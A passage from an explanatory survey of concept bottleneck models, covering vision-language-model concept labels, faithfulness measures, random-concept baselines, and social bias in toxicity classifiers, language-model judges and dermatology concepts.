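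Debole and colleagues compared VLM labels with human ones on three datasets. Shapes3D contains computer-generated rooms, each with one object. Its 42 concepts are the possible colours of the floor, wall and object, and the object's possible sizes and shapes. The task is to decide whether the object is a red pill. CelebA contains photographs of celebrities, and the task is to predict the recorded gender from 39 other attributes, such as eyeglasses or a smile. The third dataset, CUB, covers 200 bird species. Every method used the concept list that came with the human labels, so invalid phrases did not affect the results.

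In the table, the first figure is precision, which falls when the VLM marks concepts that people didn't mark. The second is recall, which falls when the VLM misses concepts that people marked. Both are averages over concepts.

| Labeller | Shapes3D | CelebA | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.32 / 0.30 | 0.58 / 0.65 | 0.53 / 0.58 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.18 / 0.64 | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.97 / 0.90 |
| LLaVA | 0.13 / 0.13 | 0.69 / 0.67 | 0.92 / 0.66 |

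The poor results on Shapes3D are surprising, because the concepts are as simple as "red wall". Picking one colour, size and shape at random would give about 0.12 on both measures, so LLaVA did hardly better than guessing. Debole and colleagues suspect that the images are the problem, since VLMs are trained mostly on other kinds of picture, while their training data must have included words for colours and shapes. CLIP's figures are somewhat inflated, because the researchers used some of the human labels to fit a cut-off for each concept that turned its scores into yes or no. A developer who needs a VLM to supply labels wouldn't have those human labels.

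Grounding DINO's near-perfect precision on CUB may also overstate how well the model detects wing bars and bellies. If the experiment still asked only about concepts on the class's list, and the lists came from CUB's species-wide labels, Grounding DINO could hardly have marked a wrong concept. This would also fit its low precision on the other two datasets, which have only two classes, so the lists would exclude very little.

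### Measuring the quality of learned concepts

Debole and colleagues then trained CBMs on the VLM labels and compared them with a standard CBM trained on human labels. They measured task performance by the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect classifier. They evaluated the concepts with four measures.

Concept AUC is the AUROC familiar from truth probes, averaged over concepts.

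LEAK measures how much better the learned scores predict the task label than the true concept labels do. The procedure sorts the concepts by their correlation with the task label, weakest first. It then trains two linear classifiers on the first ℓ concepts, one using the learned scores and one using the true labels, and takes the difference in F1:

gap(ℓ) = F1 from scores − F1 from true labels.

LEAK averages the positive gaps over all *k* values of ℓ and divides by the largest value that this average could have:

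LEAK = (1 / *kZ*) Σ max(gap(ℓ), 0), where *Z* = 1 − the average F1 from true labels.

Weakly correlated concepts should be poor predictors. If the scores named after them predict the label well, the information must come from something else.

Disentanglement measures whether each score carries information about one concept only. A random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees, predicts each true concept from all the learned scores. Let *R*ᵢⱼ be the importance of score *i* for predicting concept *j*, and let *P*ᵢⱼ be *R*ᵢⱼ divided by the total importance of score *i*. The disentanglement of score *i* is

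*D*ᵢ = 1 + Σⱼ *P*ᵢⱼ logₖ *P*ᵢⱼ.

Disentanglement equals 1 if a score helps to predict only one concept and 0 if it helps equally with all *k*. The formula does not depend on which concept that is, so a score named "ulcer" that carries information only about crust would be perfectly disentangled.

The oracle impurity score allows for concepts that really do go together. It compares the importances *R*ᵢⱼ with the importances *R*\*ᵢⱼ obtained by predicting the true concepts from the true labels themselves:

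OIS = (2 / *k*) Σᵢⱼ (*R*ᵢⱼ − *R*\*ᵢⱼ)².

If beards and baldness often occur together in the data, an equally strong link between the learned concepts does not raise the score. Zero is best, but Parisini and colleagues found the score to be clearly positive even for models with rounded concept scores, so small differences in it mean little.

### Good predictions from poor concepts

| Data | Source of concept labels | Task F1 | Concept AUC | LEAK | Disentanglement | Impurity |
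|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D | People | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.18 | 0.99 | 0.08 |
| Shapes3D | LLaVA | 0.54 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Shapes3D | CLIP (LaBo) | 0.76 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| Shapes3D | CLIP (label-free) | 0.96 | 0.31 | 0.64 | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| Shapes3D | Grounding DINO | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| CelebA | People | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.74 | 0.13 |
| CelebA | LLaVA | 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.39 | 0.16 |
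| CelebA | CLIP (LaBo) | 0.97 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| CelebA | CLIP (label-free) | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| CelebA | Grounding DINO | 0.98 | 0.32 | 0.92 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| CUB | People | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.09 |
| CUB | LLaVA | 0.66 | 0.43 | 0.02 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| CUB | CLIP (LaBo) | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| CUB | CLIP (label-free) | 0.68 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
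| CUB | Grounding DINO | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.10 |

On CelebA, every model has a task F1 of at least 0.95, and three of the four trained on VLM labels score higher than the one trained on human labels. Their concepts are much worse on every measure of quality except LEAK, where LaBo scores almost the same as the standard CBM. A developer who looked only at task performance would choose the label-free model, whose disentanglement is 0.29, compared with 0.74 for the standard CBM.

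The importances *R*ᵢⱼ also show that, in the label-free model for Shapes3D, the score for "green object" carries information about lime objects and about green and lime floors and walls. The score is closer to a detector of greenish colour anywhere in the room than of green objects.

LLaVA's LEAK of 0.99 on CelebA may come partly from its prompt, which reveals the person's gender, the class to be predicted. If that information influences LLaVA's answers about makeup or beards, the detector learns to make those scores follow gender. But human labels don't prevent leakage either, since the standard CBM, which uses them, has a LEAK of 0.41 on the same data.

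The low LEAK values on CUB are weak evidence that the concepts leak little information. LEAK counts only improvements over the true labels, and CUB's species-wide labels are already enough to identify the species, so the learned scores can improve on them very little. Debole and colleagues add that a model that predicts the task poorly will tend to have a low LEAK for that reason alone, as Grounding DINO does on Shapes3D.

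Across 75 trained models, concept AUC had a rank correlation of 0.86 with disentanglement and −0.76 with impurity, so these three measures mostly agree. The 75 models are five repeats of each of the 15 combinations in the table, so they are weaker evidence than 75 independent models would be.

### AUC values below one half

Many of the concept AUROCs are hard to take at face value. A useless detector should have an AUROC near 0.5. A value of 0.25 means that pictures without the concept usually score higher than pictures with it, so multiplying the scores by −1 would give a fairly good detector, with an AUROC of 0.75. It would be odd for CLIP to rank 112 properties of birds backwards on average.

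The numbers would make more sense as 2 × AUROC − 1, where guessing gives 0 and 0.25 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.625. They could also be areas under a precision–recall curve, where guessing gives each concept's frequency, which is often well below 0.5. Debole and colleagues describe the measure as AUROC, so neither reading is certain. Until someone checks the calculation, it's safer not to say that a model with 0.25 is worse than guessing, or to rank the VLM-trained models by small differences in this column.

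The direction of the scores doesn't affect the main comparison, which is based on disentanglement, because a random forest can use a reversed score as easily as a normal one. Disentanglement is far lower for the VLM-trained models in every case except Grounding DINO on CUB. If the AUCs are correct as printed, the "white belly" score tends to be higher for birds without a white belly, so it doesn't represent the concept faithfully.

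Debole and colleagues used fairly small VLMs and acknowledge that larger ones might label better. *Are Multimodal Large Language Models Good Annotators for Image Tagging?* (2026) tested the more recent Qwen3-VL and found that its labels were not yet comparable to human ones overall, especially on a dataset with many uncommon or ambiguous categories. But for some of those categories, models trained on its labels did better than models trained on human labels, because the human annotators had made many mistakes. VLM labels can therefore be useful even when they don't match flawed human labels. These results will soon be out of date.

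### Why random concepts predict well

The models that Debole and colleagues tested originally used much longer concept lists. For birds, the label-free CBM had 370 concepts, VLG-CBM had 723 and LaBo had at least 2,000, compared with 112 in the experiment. The models performed worse on the task with the shorter list, and the researchers suggest that a longer list lets more information through, regardless of what the concepts are called.

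A post-hoc concept bottleneck model (CBM) keeps a trained network fixed and adds a concept layer and a task predictor on top. In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) tested the extreme case by filling the concept layer with random weights, so that each "concept" was an arbitrary weighted sum of the network's activations, and training only the task predictor. On four datasets, accuracy rose with the number of random concepts towards that of the network without a bottleneck. Real concept sets of the same size were only marginally more accurate.

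A small example explains why. Suppose the network has two activations, *a* and *b*, and the random concepts are

"striped" = *a* + 2*b*, "ulcerated" = 3*a* − *b*.

If the right answer depends on *a* − *b*, the task predictor can recover it exactly, because

*a* − *b* = (3 × "ulcerated" − 2 × "striped") / 7.

The result looks like any other readable formula, with a positive weight on "ulcerated" and a negative weight on "striped", but the two names are arbitrary. Training produces such weights without anyone intending it.

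Srivastava and colleagues proved a general version. Let the network have *d* activations, let *k* be the number of random concepts, and let *w* be the weights of any linear classifier on the activations. The best linear classifier on the random concepts can imitate it with an expected squared error of at most

λ(1 − *k*/*d*)‖*w*‖²,

where λ measures how much the activations vary in their most variable direction. The bound falls in a straight line as concepts are added and reaches zero at *k* = *d*. Schmalwasser and colleagues show that far fewer can be enough. If a network has 512 activations but they vary in only 40 independent directions, 40 random concepts almost always determine all 512. When the activations lie on a curved surface instead, the number needed grows in proportion to the surface's dimension and only slowly with *d*, though recovering the activations may then take a nonlinear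 task predictor.

Srivastava and colleagues respond by limiting how many concepts each decision may use, for example to five, and comparing models at the same limit. Random concepts do badly under such a limit, so it separates them from meaningful ones. The limit doesn't help if the concept labels themselves contain the class, because a few concepts can then be enough to reveal it.

### Concepts learned from other pictures

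High task accuracy is thus weak evidence that the concepts are accurate, and Schmalwasser and colleagues examine the concept layer directly. They call the layer faithful if no other weights would give it a lower average error against the true concepts on the images where the model will be used. A poor detector can therefore be faithful if no better one is possible with the fixed network.

One threat to faithfulness arises when developers avoid VLM labels by training concepts on a separate labelled collection such as Broden. Stripes on fabric may produce different activations from stripes on a bird, even though "striped" means the same in both. A theorem from 2010 limits the damage:

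error on task pictures ≤ error on training pictures + ½*D* + Ω + λ′.

*D* is the divergence between the two collections, Ω accounts for the limited number of pictures, and λ′ is the lowest combined error that a single detector can achieve on both collections. Schmalwasser and colleagues assume that λ′ is negligible because the concept's meaning doesn't change. That is optimistic for a linear detector, since one flat boundary may not work for both fabric and feathers even if the concept means the same thing in each.

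To estimate *D*, they train a discriminator, a classifier that tries to tell from the activations which collection a picture came from. If its error rate is ε, then

*D* ≈ 2(1 − 2ε).

A discriminator that guesses at random has ε = 0.5 and *D* = 0. One that is wrong 10% of the time has *D* = 1.6, which adds 0.8 to the bound. A yes-or-no detector's error can't exceed 1 anyway, so a bound this large guarantees almost nothing.

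The estimate may still be useful for ranking collections, and it needs no concept labels for the task pictures. On Elements, a set of computer-generated coloured and textured shapes, its correlation with the actual loss of accuracy between collections was above 0.9. With CUB and Broden it was above 0.85, but there were only four pairings of the two collections, and two of them paired a collection with itself. In the mixed pairings, the pictures with a concept came from one collection and those without it from the other. A detector for "beak" could then learn to tell Broden from CUB, and it would fail on new pictures exactly when the collections are easy to tell apart. This design may partly explain the high correlation.

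### When a labeller's mistakes bias a concept

VLM labels avoid the change of pictures, since the VLM can label the task's own, but they contain mistakes. Schmalwasser and colleagues derive which mistakes matter. Write *f*(*x*) for the network's activations, *c*\* for the true concept label, *c̃* for the VLM's label and *ĉ* for the detector's score. For the usual linear detectors, training stops improving when

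E[(*ĉ* − *c̃*) ⊗ *f*(*x*)] = 0,

where E is the average over pictures and ⊗ multiplies the error on every concept by every activation. In other words, no activation could be used to reduce the remaining errors. For the detector to be the best one for the true labels as well, the same must hold with *c*\* in place of *c̃*. The difference between the two conditions is

E[(*c̃* − *c*\*) ⊗ *f*(*x*)] = 0.

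So the VLM's labels do no harm if they are correct, or if their errors are unrelated to every activation.

Suppose an activation that detects water has the values (1, 1, 0, 0) on four pictures. None of the pictures shows a boat, but the VLM labels both water pictures "boat", so its errors are (+1, +1, 0, 0). The products of the errors and the water values add up to 2, so the condition fails. A detector that multiplies the water value by a single weight would learn a weight of 1 from these labels, but 0 from the true labels.

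Suppose the second picture does show a boat, and the VLM wrongly labels the first picture "boat" and misses the boat in the second. The errors are (+1, −1, 0, 0), which sum to zero. The detector learns a weight of 0.5, just as it would from the true labels, because half of the water pictures are labelled "boat" either way.

The cancellation has to hold for every activation. If another activation detects piers and only the first picture has a pier, its values are (1, 0, 0, 0), the sum is 1, and the detector learns to link boats with piers. The detector with a weight of 0.5 is faithful by this definition, even though it responds only to water. VLM labels that meet the condition are as good as human labels for training, but even human labels can teach a detector to find tails by looking at heads.

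### Replacing the task predictor with the correct rule

Elements allowed a direct test because its true concepts are known. Each picture shows one object, such as a red striped square, and the model has to classify it as one of 36 combinations of colour, texture and shape. Schmalwasser and colleagues trained concept layers on different labels and pictures, each with its own learned task predictor. They then replaced each predictor with an oracle, the correct rule for getting from concepts to classes. The oracle predicts "red striped square" because the concept scores indicate red, striped and square, which is how a user would assume the model works.

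| Training of the concepts | Concept accuracy (%) | Task accuracy, learned predictor (%) | Task accuracy, correct rule (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels, task pictures | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| True labels, several objects that all have the concept | 70 | 100 | 99 |
| True labels, several objects, at least one with the concept | 89 | 100 | 85 |
| True labels, very different pictures | 77 | 100 | 21 |
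| Task pictures, 25% of labels flipped at random | 98 | 100 | 98 |
| Task pictures, CLIP | 56 | 99 | 54 |
| Task pictures, DINOv3 | 58 | 100 | 78 |
| Task pictures, Grounding DINO | 85 | 100 | 4 |

DINOv3 is a newer image model, used here like CLIP to compare pictures with phrases. All eight models are nearly perfect with their own task predictors. Under the correct rule instead, the concepts from Grounding DINO identify the object 4% of the time, barely above the 3% expected from guessing. The learned predictor evidently maps the scores to the classes in some other way, as it can with random concepts.

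Concept accuracy is a poor guide to these results. Any one picture lacks most of the colours, textures and shapes, so a detector can be right most of the time by answering no, and Grounding DINO could score 85% while rarely detecting anything. In the second row, by contrast, concept accuracy is only 70%, but the result under the correct rule is almost perfect. The learned directions there had a cosine similarity of 0.97 with the true ones, so the low accuracy probably comes from a misplaced cut-off between yes and no. That wouldn't matter if the rule picks whichever of red, blue and green scores highest.

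Comparing directions can also be misleading. The concept directions of the model trained on randomly flipped labels had a cosine similarity of only 0.02 with the true directions, about as low as for the models trained on VLM labels, but its concepts were 98% accurate. This supports the earlier caution about Ramaswamy and colleagues' CAVs, that very different directions can give the same answers.

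These are flat shapes on a white background, which were rare in Grounding DINO's training data, so the 4% is little guide to its performance on photographs. Schmalwasser and colleagues also compared VLM labels with human ones for 50 of CUB's concepts and again found that the errors were significantly correlated with activations. They had no correct rule for species in CUB, and some of the apparent errors may be mistakes in the human labels.

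### Two difficulties with the error condition

Schmalwasser and colleagues explain the success of the randomly flipped labels by saying that random errors average out. Strictly, they don't. If each yes-or-no label flips with probability *p*, the average label for a picture is

*p* + (1 − 2*p*)*c*\*.

With *p* = 0.25, the average label is 0.75 for pictures with the concept and 0.25 for pictures without it. The average error is therefore −0.25 when the concept is present and +0.25 when it is absent. This error depends on the concept, so it is correlated with any activation that tracks the concept. The condition therefore fails.

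Flipping labels shrinks every score towards one half. A cut-off at 0.5 still gives the right answer, and pictures with the concept still score higher than pictures without it, which is why the model passed the test. But the scores are wrong, so a doctor who read 0.75 as a probability would be misled. The researchers saw no significant correlations when they flipped 40% of labels, probably because each activation tracks a concept only weakly and their test was strict. The condition is more demanding than most users need, since a detector can violate it and still make every yes-or-no decision correctly.

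Real labellers seldom miss a concept and wrongly mark it at the same rate. If a labeller marks only 40% of the pictures that have a concept and never marks the others, the average label is 0.4 for pictures with the concept and 0 for the rest. A detector that learns these averages still ranks the pictures correctly, but with a cut-off at 0.5 it would never report the concept.

The other difficulty is with the proposed measure of harmful errors, the average strength of the correlation between a VLM's errors and the network's activations. On Elements it was 0.142 for Grounding DINO, 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3, so Schmalwasser and colleagues prefer Grounding DINO as the labeller under this criterion. Under the correct rule, however, Grounding DINO scored 4%, CLIP 54% and DINOv3 78%, which reverses the measure's ranking.

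This can happen when a labeller always marks the concept as absent. Its error is 0 when the concept is absent and −1 when it is present, so the errors correlate with each activation exactly as strongly as the concept does. If individual activations correlate only weakly with the concept, the average correlation is low even though the labels contain no information. Schmalwasser and colleagues report that Grounding DINO detected many of the concepts poorly, which is close to this case. It labelled "triangle" and "blue" perfectly, but naming the object also requires the texture and all the other colours and shapes.

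Correlation also doesn't measure how large the errors are. In the researchers' own analysis, concepts become unfaithful when errors are both large and correlated with activations, so ranking labellers by correlation alone omits one of the two conditions. The ranking may also be partly due to chance, since it compares three labellers on one artificial dataset, with differences as small as 0.013.

A simpler check would be to count separately how often the labeller misses a concept that is present and how often it marks one that is absent. This would have exposed a labeller that rarely marks concepts as present. Like the error correlations and the test with the correct rule, this check requires true labels for some of the task's own pictures, and developers used VLMs to avoid collecting those labels. A small number may be enough, and *Concepts Worth Having* (2026) proposes using a small number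 of human annotations to refine the VLM's concepts as well.

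## Social bias in concepts defined by classifiers

Human annotations can correct a VLM's labels only if the annotators apply each word the same way to everyone. When they don't, a detector can learn to link a concept with a social group, just as it can link ulcers with crusts or boats with water. Most of its errors then affect that group. For example, a detector for "toxic" that responds to a dialect will keep flagging harmless posts by its speakers.

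A classifier can learn to link a concept with a social group in three ways. Annotators may apply a label more readily to one group, and the classifier learns to do the same. The labels may be correct, but the training data may show a group mostly in one kind of example, such as the word "gay" mostly in insults. Or the labels may come from a vision-language model that learned stereotypes from its training images and captions, for example that nurses are women. The remedy depends on the source. If the training data lacks certain kinds of examples, developers need to collect them, but collecting more data doesn't correct for annotators' prejudice.

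### "Toxicity" as a scoring service defines it

Since 2017 Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, has run Perspective API, a free service that scores the toxicity of a short text from 0 to 1. Jigsaw describes a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and is likely to drive people out of a discussion. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) point out that annotators were told to label a comment toxic if it met either condition. The model therefore learned a broader concept than the one described to users. Outsiders can explore that concept only by submitting texts and looking at the scores.

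*The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) compares the toxicity scores of paired sentences. "I saw him yesterday" scored 6%, and "I saw his ass yesterday" scored 95%. In African American English, "his ass" can mean "him", and speakers of the dialect hear nothing toxic in the second sentence.

To find out where such differences come from, Sap and colleagues examined two collections of tweets that crowdworkers had labelled. They estimated from each tweet's vocabulary how likely it was to be in African American English. The more likely this was, the more often the crowdworkers had called the tweet "offensive" in one collection (correlation 0.42) or "abusive" in the other (0.35). They then trained a classifier on each collection and compared its errors on African American English and on "White-aligned" English, their term for the vocabulary typical of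 white users. A false positive here is a tweet given the label by the classifier but not by the crowdworkers.

| Label learned | Dialect | False positives (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive | African American English | 46.3 | 94.3 |
| Offensive | White-aligned English | 9.0 | 87.5 |
| Abusive | African American English | 26.0 | 81.4 |
| Abusive | White-aligned English | 4.5 | 82.7 |

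The classifier for "offensive" is more accurate on African American English, although it wrongly flags nearly half of the inoffensive tweets in that dialect. This is possible because the collection contains few inoffensive tweets in the dialect. Its makers began by searching Twitter for terms from a hate speech database, and crowdworkers labeled 77% of the tweets "offensive". The share is even higher in African American English, so the output of a classifier that flags almost every tweet in the dialect usually matches the crowdworkers' labels.

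The crowdworkers' labels may have been wrong. Sap and colleagues asked new annotators whether tweets could offend anyone, counting "no" as 0, "maybe" as 0.5 and "yes" as 1. Tweets in African American English averaged 0.55, but only 0.44 when the annotators knew the dialect or the author's likely race. Part of the bias therefore comes from human labels, and the false-positive rates above, which treat those labels as the truth, probably understate the bias. The lower average isn't necessarily correct, though, because some annotators may have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced.

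### Identity terms and missed abuse

Unequal representation in training data explains a different error. In Jigsaw's own early tests, its toxicity classifier, Perspective, scored "I am a gay man" as toxic. Jigsaw's researchers showed that classifiers wrongly treat identity terms as signs of toxicity when those terms appear too often in abusive training examples.

Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, see the same pattern in the results of HateCheck, a 2021 test suite for hate-speech detectors. The four models tested correctly classified only 18% to 40% of harmless sentences in which people used a reclaimed slur for their own group, but almost all sentences with harmless swearing. Friendly swearing is common in ordinary text, while friendly uses of slurs are rare, so the models had learned that only swearing could be harmless.

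A detector can also fail a group by missing the abuse aimed at it. Hartmann and colleagues cite an abusive Hindi word that scored 0.10 on Perspective, while the same insult in English scored 0.97. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of Perspective and four other commercial services in 2024. On ToxiGen, a partly machine-written set of mostly slur-free statements about social groups, Perspective wrongly flagged 1.2% of the harmless statements and missed 75.4% of the hateful ones. Google's separate moderation service had the opposite problem. It flagged 385 of 400 statements about Jewish people, although only half of the 400 were hateful.

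The auditors also computed an AUROC for each target group, mixing texts about the group with an equal number of texts from the whole collection. On ToxiGen, Perspective reached 0.90 for women, 0.75 for Black people and 0.73 for LGBTQIA+ people. The auditors acknowledge that some of this gap may come from the test, since the statements about one group could be harder to judge than those about another.

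### When the score replaces the word

In their review of Perspective, Hartmann and colleagues found 223 papers that used it. In 83 of them, researchers tested Perspective against labelled data. In the other 140, they relied on its scores to study online discussion (50 papers), filter training text for language models (29) or grade the models' output (61). Researchers who rely on the scores may conclude that a forum became more toxic when they only measured a shift in its posts towards whatever Perspective responds to. If more speakers of African American English joined the forum, the average score could rise without any increase in rudeness.

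The score is also easy to misread because Jigsaw scaled it on data that were half toxic. Even if a score of 0.8 were an accurate probability for such data, meaning odds of 4 to 1 that a comment is toxic, it would be too high for a forum where 5% of comments are toxic. The odds there before reading a comment are 1 to 19, so the same evidence gives odds of 4 to 19, or a probability of about 17%.

Jigsaw also retrained the model without numbering the versions or announcing every update. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023) reports that when researchers rescored RealToxicityPrompts, a standard set of sentence openings for testing language models, about 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way. The number of toxic prompts fell by 49%. Rescoring also changed the ranking of 37 language models on a public toxicity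 benchmark. A new model could therefore look safer than an old one just because its developers scored it later.

Retraining the classifier was reasonable, since slurs and coded language change. The damage came from defining "toxic" by the classifier's score, which left no fixed standard for checking the new version.

Using one service for several purposes also hides its errors. Suppose developers delete every text that Perspective flags, train a language model on the rest, and then grade the model with Perspective. The filter removes harmless African American English along with the abuse, so the trained model writes less of the dialect and its grade improves.

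Researchers have measured the false positives and the changes in score, but the harm to language models is partly an inference. Hartmann and colleagues say their account of this loop rests on qualitative evidence and their review of papers. Error rates also don't measure how many people a platform silenced, which depends on its thresholds and whether a person reviews the flagged posts. Jigsaw will close Perspective on December 31, 2026, but Hartmann and colleagues have published its scores for 5.9 million texts so that others can still study them.

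### Newer classifiers and language-model judges

Perspective's concept of toxicity will remain in use after the service closes, because Detoxify, the most used open alternative, was trained on data from Jigsaw's competitions. In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) tested toxic-bert, a model from Detoxify's developer, and found that texts in African American English scored on average 1.8 times as high for toxicity as texts in standard English, and 8.8 times as high for "identity hate". This is weaker evidence of bias than a false-positive rate, because the two sets of texts may also have differed in content.

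In *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger*, Dorn, Chance and colleagues (2025) offer firmer evidence about another concept, "anger". They collected labels for 875 tweets from Los Angeles. For tweets with many features of African American English, they used only the judgements of African American annotators fluent in the dialect. Of the tweets labelled not angry, SpanEmo, a popular emotion classifier, wrongly detected anger in 25% of those in general American English and 60% of those in African American English. Swearing typical of the dialect influenced the classifiers and the annotators from outside the community more than it influenced the fluent annotators.

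Only three annotators were fluent, and the tweets date from 2010 to 2014. But the fluent annotators generally reported more emotion than the others, which should have made false positives rarer. SpanEmo also predicted more anger in neighbourhoods of the city with more African American residents (correlation 0.27), but this could reflect real differences in mood, so the labelled sample is better evidence of bias.

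Developers now often use a language model to label training data. Okpala and Cheng (2025), in *Large Language Model Annotation Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, trained classifiers on labels from GPT-4 and Llama 3 and again found more false positives on African American English. Telling the language model a tweet's dialect increased this bias, whereas the same information had made Sap and colleagues' human annotators more lenient. Perhaps naming the dialect prompts people to reconsider their first impression but gives the language model another feature correlated with the label "hateful". In *Who Speaks Matters* (2025), dialect markers in a text changed language models' hate speech classifications more often than explicitly stating the speaker's identity did.

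A language model asked to play an annotator from a particular group isn't a reliable substitute for a person either. Giorgi, Cima and colleagues (2025), in *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations*, found that models given such personas have biases that differ significantly from those of human annotators.

Different judges can also apply the same word in nearly opposite ways. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) asked several models whether to flag the same texts, taken from seven safety benchmarks, as unsafe. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of the harmless texts, while OLMo-2-7B missed 54% of the harmful ones. A later model, GPT-5.4-mini, flagged 10% of the harmless texts and missed 19% of the harmful ones. These overall rates don't show which groups the errors affect.

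Sabadin and colleagues tested five open systems, including two current guard models built for moderation, in eleven languages. They measured whether each system could rank harmful sentences above harmless lookalikes as well as a single native speaker could sort them. The systems fell short in 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language. The more capable systems did better in nine languages but stayed near chance in Arabic and in Hindi written in Latin letters, so progress widened the gap between the best- and worst-served languages. An audit that counts only false positives can miss these failures entirely, because a system that cannot interpret a language, and so flags nothing in it, produces no false positives.

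Some results are encouraging. *Who Speaks Matters* reports that larger models are more robust to dialect. In *When to Invoke*, Ren, Luo and colleagues (2026) reduced the disparities between groups in language models' toxicity scores by changing only the prompts. Many of the models in these studies are small or more than a year old, so their error rates may not hold for the strongest current models.

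### Skin concepts on different skin tones

Concepts in dermatology could be unfair for similar reasons. Inflammation that looks red on pale skin may look purple, brown or grey on dark skin. A detector for "redness" trained mostly on pale skin could learn the colour red and miss inflammation on dark skin. If its labels came from dermatologists who had seen few dark-skinned patients, it could also learn their oversights.

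This is a reason to expect lower concept accuracy on dark skin, not a measurement of it. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a survey by Popoola and Sheppard (2026), cites a 2020 study in which explanations were systematically worse for demographic minorities. That makes the same problem more plausible for skin concepts but doesn't show that it occurs. The evidence is therefore weaker than for toxicity, where there are error rates for each dialect.

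Differences in diagnostic accuracy don't show whether a model detects concepts equally well in both groups. A model might detect every concept correctly on dark skin and still misdiagnose it, because the task predictor learned its weights from pale skin. Or it might diagnose both groups equally well but get the concepts wrong on dark skin, if leaked information makes up for the errors. Dark-skinned patients would then get worse explanations. Popoola and Sheppard warn more generally that a model can pass the usual fairness tests on its outputs but reason differently about different groups.

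Concept scores need to be compared with expert labels separately for each range of skin tones, because a single overall figure can hide a large gap. Suppose a redness detector correctly classifies 92% of 900 photographs of pale skin and 62% of 100 photographs of dark skin. It classifies 890 of the 1,000 photographs correctly, so its overall accuracy is 89%. The 94% agreement among dermatologists on SkinCon's labels is also an average, and doesn't by itself show that they agree equally often on every skin tone.

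Abid, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2022), in *Meaningfully Debugging Model Mistakes using Conceptual Counterfactual Explanations*, propose using concepts to find such problems. Given a misclassified picture, their method searches for a few CAVs that correct the answer when added to or subtracted from the picture's activations. They imagine a dermatologist whose classifier fails at another hospital because its patients have different skin colours. If subtracting "dark skin" corrects many of the errors, skin colour is a likely cause. But the method can only identify concepts on its list, and the probe for "dark skin" must detect skin colour and not, say, dim lighting. For ordinary photographs, Abid and colleagues kept every concept whose probe was at least 70% accurate, a test that the redness detector above would easily pass.

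### Innocent-sounding proxies

A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as sex or race, that a decision shouldn't depend on. An auditor can read a CBM's list of concepts, delete "woman" and retrain the task predictor, but the predictor can still depend on sex through another concept.

Suppose a model has to tell doctors from nurses in hospital photographs, using only the concepts "woman" and "necktie". The training data look like this:

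| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 80 | 20 |
| Nurses | 20 | 80 |
| Wearing a necktie | 90 | 10 |

Suppose also that among people of the same sex, doctors and nurses are equally likely to wear a necktie. Then if we already know a person's sex, knowing whether they wear a necktie doesn't help us predict whether they are a doctor or a nurse.

When the model can use both the "woman" and "necktie" concepts, the most accurate rule is to call every man a doctor and every woman a nurse, which is right 80% of the time. An auditor sees the weight on "woman" and deletes the concept. Of the 100 people with neckties, 90 are men and 10 are women, so 90 × 0.8 + 10 × 0.2 = 74 are doctors. Of the 100 without neckties, 74 are nurses. The retrained model therefore calls everyone with a necktie a doctor and everyone without one a nurse, and is right 74% of the time.

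After the deletion, the model labels 90% of the men and 10% of the women as doctors. This gap of 80 percentage points is smaller than the 100 points before but larger than the 60 points in the data. The model correctly labels 72 of the 80 male doctors and 2 of the 20 female doctors. Because its only concept is an item of clothing, a second auditor might assume that the weight on it harmlessly reflects how doctors dress.

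Deleting "necktie" as well may not help in a larger model, because leakage can make a score for an unrelated object carry information about sex, much as the scores in the CelebA models carried information beyond what their names described. Popoola and Sheppard also cite research showing that people can deliberately make explanations misleading so that a discriminatory model looks fair.

### Testing whether concept bottlenecks reduce bias

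In *Mitigating Bias in Concept Bottleneck Models for Fair and Interpretable Image Classification*, Tong, Salaun and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of audit on real photographs. They used 20,792 pictures of people from ImSitu, a collection labelled with activities such as frying or pedalling, and kept the 200 most common activities. Men appear in 52% of the pictures overall, but within each activity the more common gender makes up 61.5% on average. The researchers used GPT-3 to generate the concepts and CLIP to score them.

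Their measure is bias amplification, which asks how much more the model's predictions reveal about gender than the true activities do:

bias amplification = accuracy of guessing gender from the predicted activities − accuracy of guessing it from the true activities with random errors added.

The random errors lower the true labels' F1 score to match the model's, so a model isn't penalised just for making mistakes. A value of zero would mean the model's mistakes are unrelated to gender.

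| Model | Accuracy (%) | Bias amplification (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP without further training | 30.74 | 7.12 |
| Network without concepts | 44.10 | 8.68 |
| Network without concepts, debiased | 42.83 | 7.21 |
| CBM with sparse weights | 41.51 | 8.19 |
| CBM with sparse weights, debiased | 40.06 | 6.87 |
| CBM with only the highest concept scores | 43.35 | 7.84 |
| CBM with only the highest concept scores, debiased | 42.69 | 6.29 |

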